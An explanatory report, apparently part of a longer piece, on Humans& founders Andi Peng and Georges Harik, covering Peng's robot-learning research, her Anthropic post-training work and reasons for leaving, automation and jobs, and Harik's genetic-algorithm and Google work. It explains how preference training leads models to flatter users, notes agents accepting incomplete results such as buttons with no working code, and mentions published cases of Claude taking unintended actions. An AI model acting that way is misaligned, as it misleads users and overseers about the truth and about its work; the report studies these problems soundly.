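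When a property mattered to the goal, such as the colour in "go to the blue object", participants recognised this 79% of the time. About one time in five, they would have taught the robot to ignore something important. The researchers also gave participants their goals, so the study didn't test whether people can say what they want when the goals are their own. By the paper's description, participants saw each failure first without the comparison and then with it, so a second look may account for some of the improvement.

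### Asking a language model what matters

The mug method starts only after the robot has failed. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent the failure by using a language model's general knowledge. Suppose someone asks a robot to bring a fruit from a table that holds an orange, a brush and a drill. One program lists the objects in the camera image, and GPT-4 classifies each type of object as relevant or not. An image editor then blanks out everything except the orange, so the robot learns from demonstrations in which only the orange is visible.

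The training adjusts the robot's policy $\pi$, the function that turns what it sees into actions, to make this quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \pi(\hat{f}(s, \ell)) - a \rVert^2\right]$$

The camera image is $s$, the request is $\ell$, the filter is $\hat{f}$, and $a$ is the action in the demonstration. In ordinary imitation the policy gets the whole image $s$, so if the brush happened to lie next to the orange in every demonstration, the robot might learn to reach for whatever is beside the brush. The filter prevents this by removing the brush from the image the policy gets.

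In simulation, the researchers tried 13 requests, from "red heart" to "something to drink water out of", with 10 to 50 demonstrations for each. They also had 18 people from the MIT community list the relevant objects and colours, either from scratch or by correcting GPT-4's list. Robots trained on GPT-4's lists did about as well as those trained on the handwritten ones. Correcting GPT-4's lists took people significantly less time than starting from scratch, but their corrections didn't noticeably improve the results. The simulator identified every object perfectly, which made the task easier than it would be in a kitchen. But the method also worked on Spot, a four-legged robot, which learned to fetch fruit and to throw away a drink after one demonstration of each. Most of its failures happened because the captioning program misdescribed an object.

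In this experiment, a language model replaced most of the person's contribution. This is less of a problem for Peng's later view than it seems, because GPT-4 could answer only a question on which almost everyone agrees, namely what a fruit is. It couldn't have answered for the owner of the glass mug, because the right answer depended on what that owner meant. Peng and colleagues recommended keeping a person involved for high-stakes decisions and individual preferences, and *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) extended the method to include such preferences. In these papers, people are worth consulting mainly because they know best what they want, whereas in the hiring study they were doing a job that the model did better.

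*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), which is on Peng's publication list, describes a method that learns more from each answer by asking people which features of an option they liked. The method also treats what they choose to mention as evidence. If someone comparing two robot-made meals praises one for having less salt and says nothing about the plate, the plate probably doesn't matter. The paper notes that this is harder with text, because a program can change only the colour of a mug, but it is difficult to change how toxic a reply is without changing the rest of it.

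A later paper comes closest to what Humans& says it wants. *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents* (Shen, Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) criticises tests of AI agents for measuring whether an agent completes a task in one go, when many real problems need repeated work with a person. Peng is the tenth of its 14 authors. It came out after Humans& launched, so it is weaker evidence of her earlier views than the robot papers are.

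### What was her job at Anthropic?

Journalists have described Peng's job at Anthropic in three ways. The New York Times, in an article opening reposted by TelecomLive, says she was on a team that tried to stop the company's technology from telling lies or damaging users' mental health. Bellan writes in TechCrunch that she worked on reinforcement learning and post-training for Claude 3.5 to 4.5. Forbes says she worked on post-training for behaviour. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, also has an undated profile, *Andi Peng*, which says she "leads national security safety evaluations at Anthropic" while still a doctoral student at MIT.

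The three press descriptions are compatible. Post-training shapes both a model's honesty and its responses to people in distress, so the work the Times describes could be part of the work TechCrunch describes. The MATS profile describes different work, national security evaluations, which usually test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. Anthropic released the first Claude 3.5 model in June 2024 and the first 4.5 model in September 2025, so she had time to do more than one job. The profile probably describes an earlier job, since it still lists her as a student, but the evaluations could also have been one part of a broader role.

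"Safety research" therefore describes only part of Peng's work. The term fits the Times and MATS descriptions well, but reinforcement learning on Claude also made the models better at programming and long tasks, and TechCrunch's description doesn't separate that from safety. If she worked directly on those abilities, she helped train Claude to do the kind of autonomous work she later objected to. She can fairly be described as a post-training researcher with substantial safety responsibilities.

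None of the four descriptions connects her to a particular result, so credit for Claude's behaviour belongs to Anthropic as a whole. Alwin Peng, who has also published with Anthropic staff, is a different researcher.

### How approval leads to flattery

Sycophancy is a version of the mug problem. Developers often train a model by showing people two replies and asking which is better. People prefer accurate replies, but they also tend to like replies that agree with them, and their choice doesn't show which feature they were responding to. The model can therefore learn to agree, just as the robot learned in the factory that material matters. Peng had thought about such problems before. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is on Peng's publication list.

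In the usual method, developers first train a separate reward model to predict people's choices. It gives each reply a score $r$, and the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B depends on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Imagine that a student asks for an opinion on a weak essay. Reply A praises it, reply B explains what is wrong, and 60% of raters prefer the praise. The scores then differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Reinforcement learning then favours the praise, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. If $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of A over B by

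$$e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, that is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A model that started out equally likely to give either reply would praise the essay about 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters wanted the criticism. The numbers are invented, and real training never reaches this ideal, but the example shows how a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a model.

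The robot papers' solution of asking people which features they care about only partly carries over. It helps when the trainer has misunderstood people, because the mug's owner can truthfully say that the material doesn't matter. But it doesn't help much when what people enjoy differs from what is good for them, since the student may truthfully say that they liked the praise.

### Measuring honesty and responses to distress

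To measure sycophancy, a developer can ask a model questions with known answers, then have a simulated user object without giving a reason. If the model abandons 150 of 1,000 correct answers, its sycophancy rate on this test is 15%. The developer also needs cases where the user's objection is right, because a model that never changed its answers would score perfectly on the first test but be frustrating to work with when it was wrong.

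Tests of honesty have a similar problem. A tester can ask about a book that doesn't exist and count how often the model invents a plot, but a model could pass by claiming ignorance about everything. The test must therefore also include real books.

Responses to people in distress are harder to score because there is rarely one correct reply. Testers write or simulate conversations, some with clear signs of danger and some with none, and have clinicians or another model grade the replies against written criteria. False alarms matter because most users aren't in danger. Suppose 10 of 10,000 users are at risk, and a model offers a crisis line to 99% of them and to 1% of everyone else. About 10 of every 11 people who see the crisis line aren't at risk. Long conversations need their own tests, since a model that responds well to one alarming message may still agree a little more at each turn with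 someone whose beliefs are becoming delusional.

Once a test has found a weakness, developers can change the examples the model learns from. Big Technology reported that Anthropic has people write messages in which a desired trait would be relevant, along with replies that show it, and then trains Claude to imitate those replies. For the weak essay, such a reply might name what works and then say plainly that the argument fails. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, told the publication that we value friends for telling us what we need to hear, not for capturing our attention. Developers can also change what earns a high score in reinforcement learning, for example by telling graders the correct answer before they compare two replies. Graders are then less likely to choose a wrong reply because it sounds confident and agreeable, but this doesn't help with questions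 that have no agreed answer.

By late 2026, Anthropic had divided this kind of work between two teams. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the alignment team trains Claude to be honest and harmless and tests whether it stays that way in a wide range of situations. In October 2026 the team published examples of Claude taking unintended actions, both in tests and in the company's own use, so its work now extends well beyond what Claude says to users. The other team, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, studies Claude's effects on people's wellbeing, reasoning and relationships. In March 2026 it published a study in which nearly 81,000 users described how they use AI and what they hope and fear from it. Researchers can use such interviews to find harms that nobody thought to test for, but are less likely to find sycophancy this way, because users may not notice it until much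 later.

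## Why Andi Peng left Anthropic, and her later departure from Humans&amp;

In the New York Times interview that accompanied the launch of Humans& in January 2026, Andi Peng explained why she left Anthropic. She said Anthropic was training its model to work autonomously and "loved to highlight how its models churned" on a task for eight, 24 or 50 hours. That had never been her motivation, she said in remarks that Landymore reprinted.

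These words are milder than the paraphrase by the Times reporter Cade Metz. His opening, which TelecomLive reposted, referred to technology to replace workers systematically. Peng mentioned neither jobs nor replacement in the remarks that Landymore reprinted, and a company can train a model to work alone for 30 hours without wanting anyone to lose a job.

Nobody can check her motivation directly, but her earlier research mostly fits it. Her description of Anthropic is easier to test because the company published a lot about its long runs.

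### Were the long runs real?

When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said the model could "work continuously for several hours". It cited Rakuten, a Japanese technology company that had used the model to refactor open-source software (reorganise the code without changing what it does) for seven hours. Four months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* reported that the new model had stayed focused "for more than 30 hours on complex, multi-step tasks", and quoted a customer who also described more than 30 hours of autonomous coding. The press immediately repeated the figure, and Axios' *Anthropic's latest Claude model can work for 30 hours on its own* (2025) called it a big step up from Opus 4's seven hours.

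According to Fortune (2025), the model built an entire software application during the 30 hours, with minimal oversight. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 in latest bid for AI agents* adds that the model wrote about 11,000 lines of code and stopped only when it had completed the task. But Edwards (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic says its new AI model “maintained focus” for 30 hours* that Anthropic gave no specific details of the tasks.

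A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a run this long needs some bookkeeping. It goes roughly like this:

1. A person describes the application.
2. The model writes some code, runs it and reads any error messages.
3. It saves notes on its progress to a file, and the surrounding software clears old material out of the text that the model reads.
4. The model rereads its notes and carries on from step 2 until it judges that the application is finished.

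Anthropic promoted both parts of step 3. Opus 4 could keep "memory files", such as a navigation guide it wrote for itself while playing Pokémon, and Sonnet 4.5 launched with new tools for storing notes and clearing old text.

The length of a run is a poor guide to the quality of the result, because the model decides when to stop. According to a conference talk summarised online by AI Engineer (2026), an agent on a long task may attempt too much at once and fill its context window before it reaches a sensible stopping point. It may also accept an incomplete result, such as a button that looks finished but has no working code behind it.

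A model that works alone may also miss something the user forgot to mention, which is closer to Peng's complaint. Suppose a clinic asks for a booking system but forgets to say that two of its doctors share a room. After working alone for 30 hours, the model may deliver a polished system that books both doctors into that room at the same time, and the clinic won't find out until patients arrive. Asking about rooms in the first hour would have avoided the problem.

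Peng's account of Anthropic therefore holds up fairly well. Her eight hours is close to the seven in the Opus 4 announcement, and her 24 hours is less than Anthropic claimed for Sonnet 4.5. The 50-hour figure has no known public source. She may have heard of longer runs inside the company, or just been using round numbers. Either way, the longest run Anthropic advertised grew about fourfold in four months, shortly before or around the time she left.

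But Peng left out some of what Anthropic was promoting. The Opus 4 announcement called the models a step towards a "virtual collaborator", and the Sonnet 4.5 announcement advertised less sycophancy and less encouragement of delusional thinking. Metz says her team worked on problems of this kind, so Anthropic was selling this sort of work and the 30-hour run as features of the same product.

### What Anthropic's leaders say about jobs

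Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied to Peng publicly, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said more alarming things about jobs than she did in her quoted remarks. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. He said companies and policymakers should stop "sugarcoating" the risk.

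Fortune (2026) followed how his forecast changed. In January 2026, the month of Peng's interview, he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned of a lasting underclass of unemployed or very low-paid people. By May he was more hopeful, and argued that people whose jobs were mostly automated would get far more done. In June he hardened his position again.

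Other people at Anthropic have expressed similar worries. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, told an interviewer that there could be a "pretty terrible decade" if AI automated office work before it produced much new biology, because people would lose their jobs before they got the benefits (Fortune, 2025). He expected the world to be "fantastic" a decade or two later. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah (2026) said in remarks published on a Vatican website that supporting displaced workers would be a moral imperative. He worried even more that the gains would stay in the few wealthy countries where companies develop AI, since no mechanism exists for sharing them globally.

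These statements partly support Metz's paraphrase. Amodei's phrase "labor substitute" is close in meaning to Metz's description of technology that replaces people in the workforce. But Amodei was describing something he fears, while Metz described something Anthropic was trying to do. A fair reading is that Anthropic's leaders expect their technology to replace many workers, say so openly, and build it anyway. Someone who objects to that outcome might not care much whether the company wants it or only accepts it.

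### How much use of Claude is automation?

Anthropic also publishes the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The reports distinguish automation, where someone hands over a whole task, from working on the task with the model. Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) reported that, in September 2025, three-quarters of companies working with Claude used it for "full task delegation", such as writing a report or a piece of software. This supports Peng's view of where the technology was heading, although companies that delegate tasks to Claude haven't necessarily dismissed the people who used to do them.

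It is less clear whether Anthropic's training caused this. Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, said the researchers didn't know whether new models could take on more or people had become more comfortable delegating to them, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Releases Report that Suggests AI Has ‘Potential’ to Displace Workers*.

Another Anthropic study, of its programming agent Claude Code, gives some support to the second explanation. In the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months, according to the main findings as posted by CFA UK, a society for investment professionals. The rise was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that people were gradually trusting the agent with more. If so, demand for autonomous work comes partly from users, and a lab that refused to train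 for it might lose them to a lab that was willing to.

### Can a machine work alone and still complement people?

In economics, a machine complements workers if it makes their work more valuable, and substitutes for them if it lets employers hire fewer of them. A machine that works alone can do either. The robot in Peng's glass-mug study, for example, fetches mugs by itself but still depends on its owner for the one thing it can't work out.

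Amodei made a similar argument about jobs in May 2026. If AI does 90% of a job, he said, the remaining 10% expands to fill the worker's time, and the worker becomes about ten times as productive. Whether this saves jobs depends on demand:

$$\frac{\text{workers needed after}}{\text{workers needed before}} = (1 - s) \times \frac{\text{demand after}}{\text{demand before}}$$

Here $s$ is the share of the work that AI does. If ten people at a firm write instruction manuals and AI starts doing 90% of each manual, one person can produce as many as all ten did before. The other nine keep their jobs only if customers want ten times as many manuals. If customers want three times as many, the firm needs three people.

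Demand does sometimes grow that much when something becomes cheap. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Software is a promising case, because many people want programs that nobody would currently pay an engineer to write. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, told Platformer that there would be "100 times more engineers than there are today", if "engineer" includes everyone who writes code or has agents write it.

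According to the formula, if AI did 90% of the work, demand for software would have to grow a thousandfold for the number of full-time engineers to grow a hundredfold. Cherny's prediction is less extreme because he was including designers and managers who write some code as part of another job. That also makes it less reassuring, since many of his new engineers would be people who already had jobs.

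The argument weakens as AI's share of the work rises above Amodei's 90%. If AI does 99%, demand has to grow a hundredfold to keep the same number of people employed, and if it does 100%, there is no human part left to expand. An Axios newsletter on Anthropic's research described the need for people as either a bottleneck that slows productivity or "a force multiplier that will keep us all employed". A company that trains its models to need less help is removing the bottleneck, and may also be removing the reason to employ people.

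Another reply doesn't depend on unemployment. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 people in detail. According to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, they were getting more done, but the study also raised concerns about fading skills, job loss and less collaboration. The engineers still had their jobs, so job counts would not have shown the problem. If an engineer asks Claude a question instead of asking a colleague, the work may go faster while the team learns less about what its members are doing. Humans& says it wants to help people work together, and this study is probably the best evidence from Anthropic that autonomous models could make them collaborate less.

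Fading skills also weaken the case for leaving people in charge of autonomous models, since an engineer who rarely writes code may get worse at spotting mistakes in it. The Claude Code study is more encouraging. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they seem to have been supervising differently rather than giving up on supervision. Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, so training a model for long tasks evidently doesn't have to stop it from asking questions.

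On balance, Peng was right that Anthropic was promoting autonomy, but autonomy and complementarity aren't opposites. It matters more whether a model consults people about the decisions that depend on them, and whether enough of those decisions remain to keep people employed. Peng doesn't address either point in her quoted remarks.

### How autonomy has grown since she left

The trend Peng objected to has continued, but the published figures measure different things. Some count the hours a model spent running, and others count the hours a person would have needed for the same work.

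| Measure | What the time refers to | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's advertised runs | How long the model ran | 7 hours for Opus 4; more than 30 for Sonnet 4.5 |
| Longest Claude Code sessions | How long the agent ran before stopping, in ordinary use | From under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes |
| METR's time horizon | How long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time | About 1 hour for Sonnet 3.7; 12 for Opus 4.6 |

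METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has the most useful of the three measures, because a slow model could run for 30 hours on something a programmer would finish in an afternoon. The rise AI Engineer reported, from about one hour to twelve, took about a year, from Anthropic's release of Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 to its release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But a model that succeeds half the time still needs someone to check its work.

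Anthropic made a similar distinction in a study of how much people steer Claude Code. Benchmarks suggest that models can do a lot of work autonomously, and that this amount is growing, but people may give them much less autonomy than they can handle. The table shows how large that gap can be.

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, according to Sify, up from low single digits before Claude Code launched in early 2025. The company's engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as they had a few years earlier. Semafor noted that Amodei had predicted in early 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within six months. Based on Sify's figure, even his own company may still have been short of that in May 2026, about eight months after his deadline, though he was right that AI's share would grow.

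Anthropic has gone much further towards the way of working that Peng described, though none of this shows that it has replaced its engineers. Her complaint was about something central to the company's plans.

### Two other resignations from Anthropic

Peng's reason was unusual among researchers who left Anthropic and explained themselves publicly. Mrinank Sharma, whose last day was 9 February 2026, wrote in *Why I Left Anthropic* that the world was in peril from several connected crises, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, at Anthropic as elsewhere. He had studied sycophancy, and his final project was about how AI assistants could "make us less human", so his interests overlapped with Peng's, but he left hoping to study poetry rather than start a rival lab. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 because he thought AI companies were racing towards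 self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*). Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with parts of what he wrote. Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners. He left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, so leaving cost him money, while Peng gave her reason as she was launching a company. If Anthropic could prove that its models were perfectly safe, Coxon would have much less reason to object, but Peng could still think it was building the wrong thing.

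### Her departure from Humans&

Peng left Humans& on 29 July 2026 and announced it on X the next day. The company had publicly launched just over six months earlier and was less than a year old. There is no record of a reason for her exit, a response from Humans&, or an announcement of what she planned to do next.

There is no evidence that she left because she thought poorly of the company, or that she no longer believed what she had told the Times. Founders leave start-ups over strategy, their role, money, health or family, and most of these reasons would have no bearing on whether she was sincere about Anthropic. Co-founders have also left similar companies early. In January 2026, two co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab announced that they were returning to OpenAI, only months after leaving it to help start the new lab (Fortune, 2026).

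Her next job would be better evidence of why she left Anthropic than her departure from Humans& is. Her explanation would be less convincing if she joined a team that trains models for long autonomous runs, though people do change their minds. If she kept working on how models and people cooperate, that would support her explanation, and any disagreement with Humans& would more likely have been about how to pursue that aim than about the aim itself.

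Peng's exit from Humans& in July 2026 changes what the remaining founders can say about their origins. She was the only one of the five founders to criticise a former employer by name when publicly explaining her departure. Zelikman criticises the whole field, and Yuchen He hasn't publicly explained why he left xAI. The press had introduced Humans& in large part through the story that Peng quit Anthropic because it wanted machines to work alone.

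## Georges Harik: genetic algorithms, early Google and the route to Humans&amp;

Georges Harik left Google in about 2005, and has since founded a messaging company, invested in start-ups and returned to AI research. He had no frontier lab to leave in 2025. Headlines that list Google among the founders' former employers are accurate, but they can make it seem that he quit Google's AI lab much as Peng quit Anthropic. He has explained publicly why he joined Humans&, and he also invested in it.

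### The compact genetic algorithm

Harik earned his doctorate in computer science at the University of Michigan. According to the World Economic Forum's *Georges Harik*, he worked on mathematical models of genetic algorithms, programs that solve problems by imitating evolution. The Org's *Georges Harik* lists him at the Illinois Genetic Algorithms Laboratory from 1993 to 1997, so he probably did much of his research there.

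Suppose a delivery firm has to decide which of 100 possible depots to open. It can write any plan as a string of 100 digits, with 1 for "open" and 0 for "closed". A genetic algorithm starts with a population of random plans and scores them. It copies the better ones and mixes pairs of them to make new plans, taking some digits from each. After many rounds, the population consists of similar, fairly good plans. The computer has to store the whole population throughout.

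Harik, Lobo and Goldberg (1999), in *The Compact Genetic Algorithm*, replaced the population with a single list of probabilities, one for each digit. Each probability is the chance that the digit is a 1, and all of them start at 0.5. The program then repeats a short loop:

1. It draws two candidates at random, using the probabilities.
2. It scores both, and the higher score wins.
3. Wherever the two candidates differ, it moves the probability a small step towards the winner's digit.
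4. It stops when every probability has reached 0 or 1, since the list then describes just one solution.

For the digit at position $k$, step 3 is

$$p_k \leftarrow p_k + \frac{1}{n}(w_k - l_k)$$

where $w_k$ is the winner's digit, $l_k$ is the loser's, and $n$ is the size of the population that the program is imitating. If the digits are the same, the probability doesn't change.

Harik and his co-authors illustrated this with a toy problem called onemax, in which the score is the number of ones. With four digits, the best solution is 1111. The table shows two updates with $n = 10$, so each step is 0.1. The first pair of candidates comes from the paper and the second is invented.

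| | Winner | Loser | Probabilities afterwards | Chance of drawing 1111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 6.25% |
| First update | 1011 (score 3) | 0101 (score 2) | 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 | 7.2% |
| Second update | 1110 (score 3) | 0010 (score 1) | 0.7, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 | 10.5% |

The second digit should be a 1, but the first update lowers the probability of a 1 there to 0.4 because only the losing candidate had one. This error occurs because the program scores whole candidates rather than individual digits. The second update happens to reverse it. Small steps leave time for such errors to cancel out, and a large population serves the same purpose in an ordinary genetic algorithm.

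Storing a population of 1,000 candidates with 100 digits each takes 100,000 bits. The compact version needs only 1,000 bits, because it stores one probability for each digit and can do so in 10 bits. On onemax with 100 digits, averaged over 50 runs, the two methods found solutions of about the same quality after scoring about the same number of candidates.

The compact version works less well when digits depend on each other. If fish goes with white wine and steak goes with red, separate probabilities for the food and the wine can't record which combinations work. Harik and colleagues called their method "basically a 1-bit optimizer" for this reason and said it wasn't a replacement for ordinary genetic algorithms. They tested it on a problem made of three-digit groups designed to mislead it, and it failed unless they made the competition between candidates much harsher. Harik wrote a separate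 report in 1999 on a method for linked digits.

He had left academic research by then. Harik, Lobo and Goldberg presented a first version of the paper, *The compact genetic algorithm* (1998), at a conference, and he listed his employer as Silicon Graphics, a computer maker. The longer version of November 1999 lists him at Google. The Org says he started at Google in January 1999 but stayed at Silicon Graphics until that December, so one of those dates is probably wrong. The Felicis partner who invested in Humans& worked under him at Silicon Graphics and followed him to Google soon afterwards.

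### Who planned AdWords?

Investors give Harik, Google's seventh employee, a lot of credit for the company's advertising business, starting with AdWords, which sells advertisements alongside search results. For example, a shoe shop can choose the words "running shoes", and its advertisement may then appear when someone searches for them.

Scale Venture Partners, an early backer of Humans&, says Harik "wrote the business plan for AdWords". The me.sh profile *Georges Harik* instead describes him as co-author of the original product plan. Edge's *Salar Kamangar* credits Kamangar, Google's ninth employee, with writing the company's first business plan and leading the small team that defined and launched AdWords.

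These accounts are compatible if Harik helped write a plan and Kamangar's team turned it into a product. The biographies don't establish that AdWords was Harik's idea, though Scale's version, which leaves out the co-author, could easily be read that way.

### How Google worked out what a page was about

His work on AdSense is much better documented, because he and a colleague patented it. AdSense places advertisements on other people's websites and shares the revenue with the owners. Someone reading a page about kitchens hasn't typed in a search, so Google had to infer the subject from the page.

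Its method grew out of a lunch conversation in late 2000 or early 2001. Gilbert and Rosenthal (2025) retell the story from Steven Levy's *In the Plex* in *Google*, an episode of their business podcast Acquired. Harik described a theory from his student days that compressing information is equivalent to understanding it. Noam Shazeer, a new engineer who later co-invented the transformer (the design behind today's large language models), was so interested that they both dropped their other work to pursue it. Many colleagues thought they were wasting their talents. Harik replied that Sanjay Ghemawat, one of Google's most admired engineers, liked the idea, and that nobody in the world was as smart as Sanjay.

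The theory makes sense because a good compression program uses short codes for what it expects and long codes for surprises. If a word has probability $p$, the ideal code for it has this length:

$$\text{bits} = -\log_2 p$$

Harik and Shazeer (2008), in *Method and apparatus for characterizing documents based on clusters of related words*, give the example of a search for "palo alto restaurants". "Palo Alto" makes up about one in 1,000 of the terms people use, so it takes about 10 bits. Once the program has seen "Palo Alto", "restaurants" takes fewer than 4 bits, because many people who search for the town want somewhere to eat. A program that knows this about people can store their searches in less space. (The reward in Quiet-STaR, two decades later, is based on the same measure.)

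Harik and Shazeer named their system PHIL, short for Probabilistic Hierarchical Inferential Learner. Harik kept the name even though a Google engineer named Phil repeatedly got emails about the system and begged him to change it, according to a passage from Levy's book quoted in *Google’s Second Most Important Algorithm?* (2018).

PHIL treats a text as the product of a few topics in the writer's mind, each of which makes certain words more likely. One topic might produce "elephant" with probability 0.5 and "grey" with probability 0.4, while another might produce "grey" and "skies". This explains why "grey" often appears with "elephant" and with "skies", though those two rarely appear together. When several active topics can produce the same word, its probability is

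$$P(\text{word}) = 1 - \prod_i (1 - w_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the chance that topic $i$ alone would produce it. Three topics with chances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%.

PHIL learned its topics from a huge number of short texts by finding words that tend to occur together, so nobody had to give it a list of topics. Its restaurant topic included the misspellings "resturants" and "restuarants", and a separate topic for eating out in Palo Alto included the names of two restaurants there.

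To interpret a page, PHIL works backwards from the words to the topics. Harik and Shazeer mention the word "jaguar", which could refer to a car or an animal. Suppose a page also contains the word "dealer", and that cars and wildlife are equally common topics. If "jaguar" is three times as likely in a text about wildlife, and "dealer" is 50 times as likely in a text about cars, then

$$\frac{P(\text{cars} \mid \text{words})}{P(\text{wildlife} \mid \text{words})} = 1 \times \frac{1}{3} \times 50 \approx 16.7$$

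If the page is about either cars or wildlife, there is a 94% chance that it is about cars. With "jaguar" alone, wildlife would have been more likely, at 75%. These numbers are invented, and the real system also had to consider pages with several topics at once. PHIL gives each likely topic a strength, and the list of strengths represents the page. It can make the same kind of list for every advertisement, so Google can look for advertisements whose topics match the page's.

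Gilbert and Rosenthal call PHIL a language model and compare the work behind it to the next-word prediction in today's chatbots. The comparison is a bit misleading because PHIL ignores word order, except in fixed names like "Palo Alto", so it treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same. It therefore couldn't have written a sentence, but an advertiser only needs to know the page's topic.

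PHIL is a Bayesian network, a type of model that represents how uncertain things depend on each other. Shazeer told Patel in *Jeff Dean &amp; Noam Shazeer* that these networks were fashionable at the time.

### How much of AdSense was his?

According to Levy, AdSense ran on PHIL, which the Google engineer Jeff Dean used in 2003 to program his version of the system in a week. The name AdSense came from Applied Semantics, a company that Google bought as it was finishing the system, and many people assumed that the technology did too. Gilbert and Rosenthal add that PHIL was apparently using 15% of Google's data-centre capacity by the middle of the decade.

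The podcast and the 2018 article both rely on Levy's book, so all three count as one account. The patent independently supports the most important part of it. Harik and Shazeer filed their first application, under PHIL's full name, in October 2002, before AdSense launched. They listed matching advertisements to web pages as one of the uses.

Other people had a large part in AdSense. Gokul Rajaram, who left Google in 2007, told Yen (2007) that at the beginning "it was just me and four engineers". Patent Leaderboard's *Georges Harik* counts 72 patents that Harik holds with Google, and he shares "Serving advertisements based on content" with several colleagues. Scale's statement that Harik "helped define AdSense's targeting engine" is therefore fair, and perhaps modest, since he co-invented its central component.

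Harik's part in Google's spelling corrector is less certain. Gilbert and Rosenthal trace the corrector to his work with Shazeer, but Dean, speaking to Patel, credited Shazeer alone.

Scale also says that AdWords and AdSense have generated hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. Google earned most of that after Harik left, with systems that thousands of other people had worked on.

### After Google

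It is unclear exactly when Harik left Google. The Org lists his job as a software engineer there as ending in September 2003, while me.sh lists him as a director of product management in 2004 and 2005. He most likely changed jobs within the company and left in 2005. He also ran Googlettes, Google's internal incubator for new businesses, and was responsible for the strategy of products such as Gmail and Google Talk.

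Even if the latest of these dates is right, he left Google about 20 years before Humans& existed, and several years before Google set up Google Brain, the research team that made it a leader in modern AI. Patent Leaderboard dates his most recent patent to April 2021, but he may have left Google long before then, because patent offices can take many years to grant a patent.

He then founded imo, a messaging app. It is probably the part of his career closest to the product Humans& planned at its launch, which the company compared to an instant messaging service with AI built in. He also became an angel investor, someone who puts their own money into very young companies, typically up to $25,000 at a time.

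Harik had returned to AI research well before he met investors on behalf of Humans&. He co-founded hslabs, an open-source AI lab. In 2017 he received machine learning patents, for which Patent Leaderboard lists no co-inventors. One covers a way to make stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, more efficient. In 2024 he co-authored the paper Quiet-STaR.

### Why he says he joined

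On 20 January 2026, the day of the launch, Harik explained his decision in a post on X that me.sh reproduces in full. He wrote that he had "that familiar feeling again" of being compelled to do something. He said he had felt it when he studied AI although everyone told him the field was dead, when he joined Google because he thought its people would change the world, and when he worked on Quiet-STaR because he wanted to know how language models could think before they spoke.

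Harik wrote that almost everyone was somewhat anxious because nobody could predict where the future was going. He thought that "training an AI to understand us, and value us is part of the answer". He said that missing "the sleepless nights and pressure of a startup" was not his reason for doing it.

Harik doesn't criticize Google or any other lab in the post. He also doesn't explain what existing models get wrong, which Zelikman did at some length. Most AI companies would say they want their models to understand and value people, so Harik's stated reason doesn't show why he needed a new company to pursue it. His affection for his co-founders, whom he calls "amazing friends", explains that better. He had already worked with two of them, and he presents Humans& as the next step after Quiet-STaR.

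Harik's publications match the post's account of his earlier interests. They are about searching, classifying and predicting, and contain little about making AI good for people. He acknowledges the change, writing that he has finally found something more appealing than studying what thinking is.

Harik also told the New York Times that "No one really accomplishes anything alone", and that it is mostly teams who build amazing things. His post ends by saying that no one changes the world alone, and Scale Venture Partners used the same sentence in its announcement. The line was probably a company slogan, so it is weak evidence of his personal beliefs. His career does support the idea, since PHIL began with a remark to a colleague over lunch and became a business only when other engineers built AdSense on it.

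Harik, who was an investor himself, also told the Times, "A lot of our investors are human, and they care where humanity is going." This may be true of individuals such as Jeff Bezos, but Nvidia and Alphabet's fund GV are investing their shareholders' money and presumably expect a return regardless.

### A founder as lead investor

Harik co-led the seed round with SV Angel. A lead investor usually examines the company, negotiates the share price and other main terms, and contributes one of the largest sums. Smaller investors then usually join on the same terms. Many do less checking because they trust that the lead has examined the company and has a reason to bargain hard.

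A founder in this role is on both sides of the deal. As a buyer he would like the shares to be cheap, but as an existing owner he would like them to be expensive, so that the company gives up less of itself for the same money. Which interest is stronger depends on how much he puts in. If he owns a share $s$ of the company before the round and invests $I$ of the total $R$, and the valuation including the new money is $P$, then afterwards he owns

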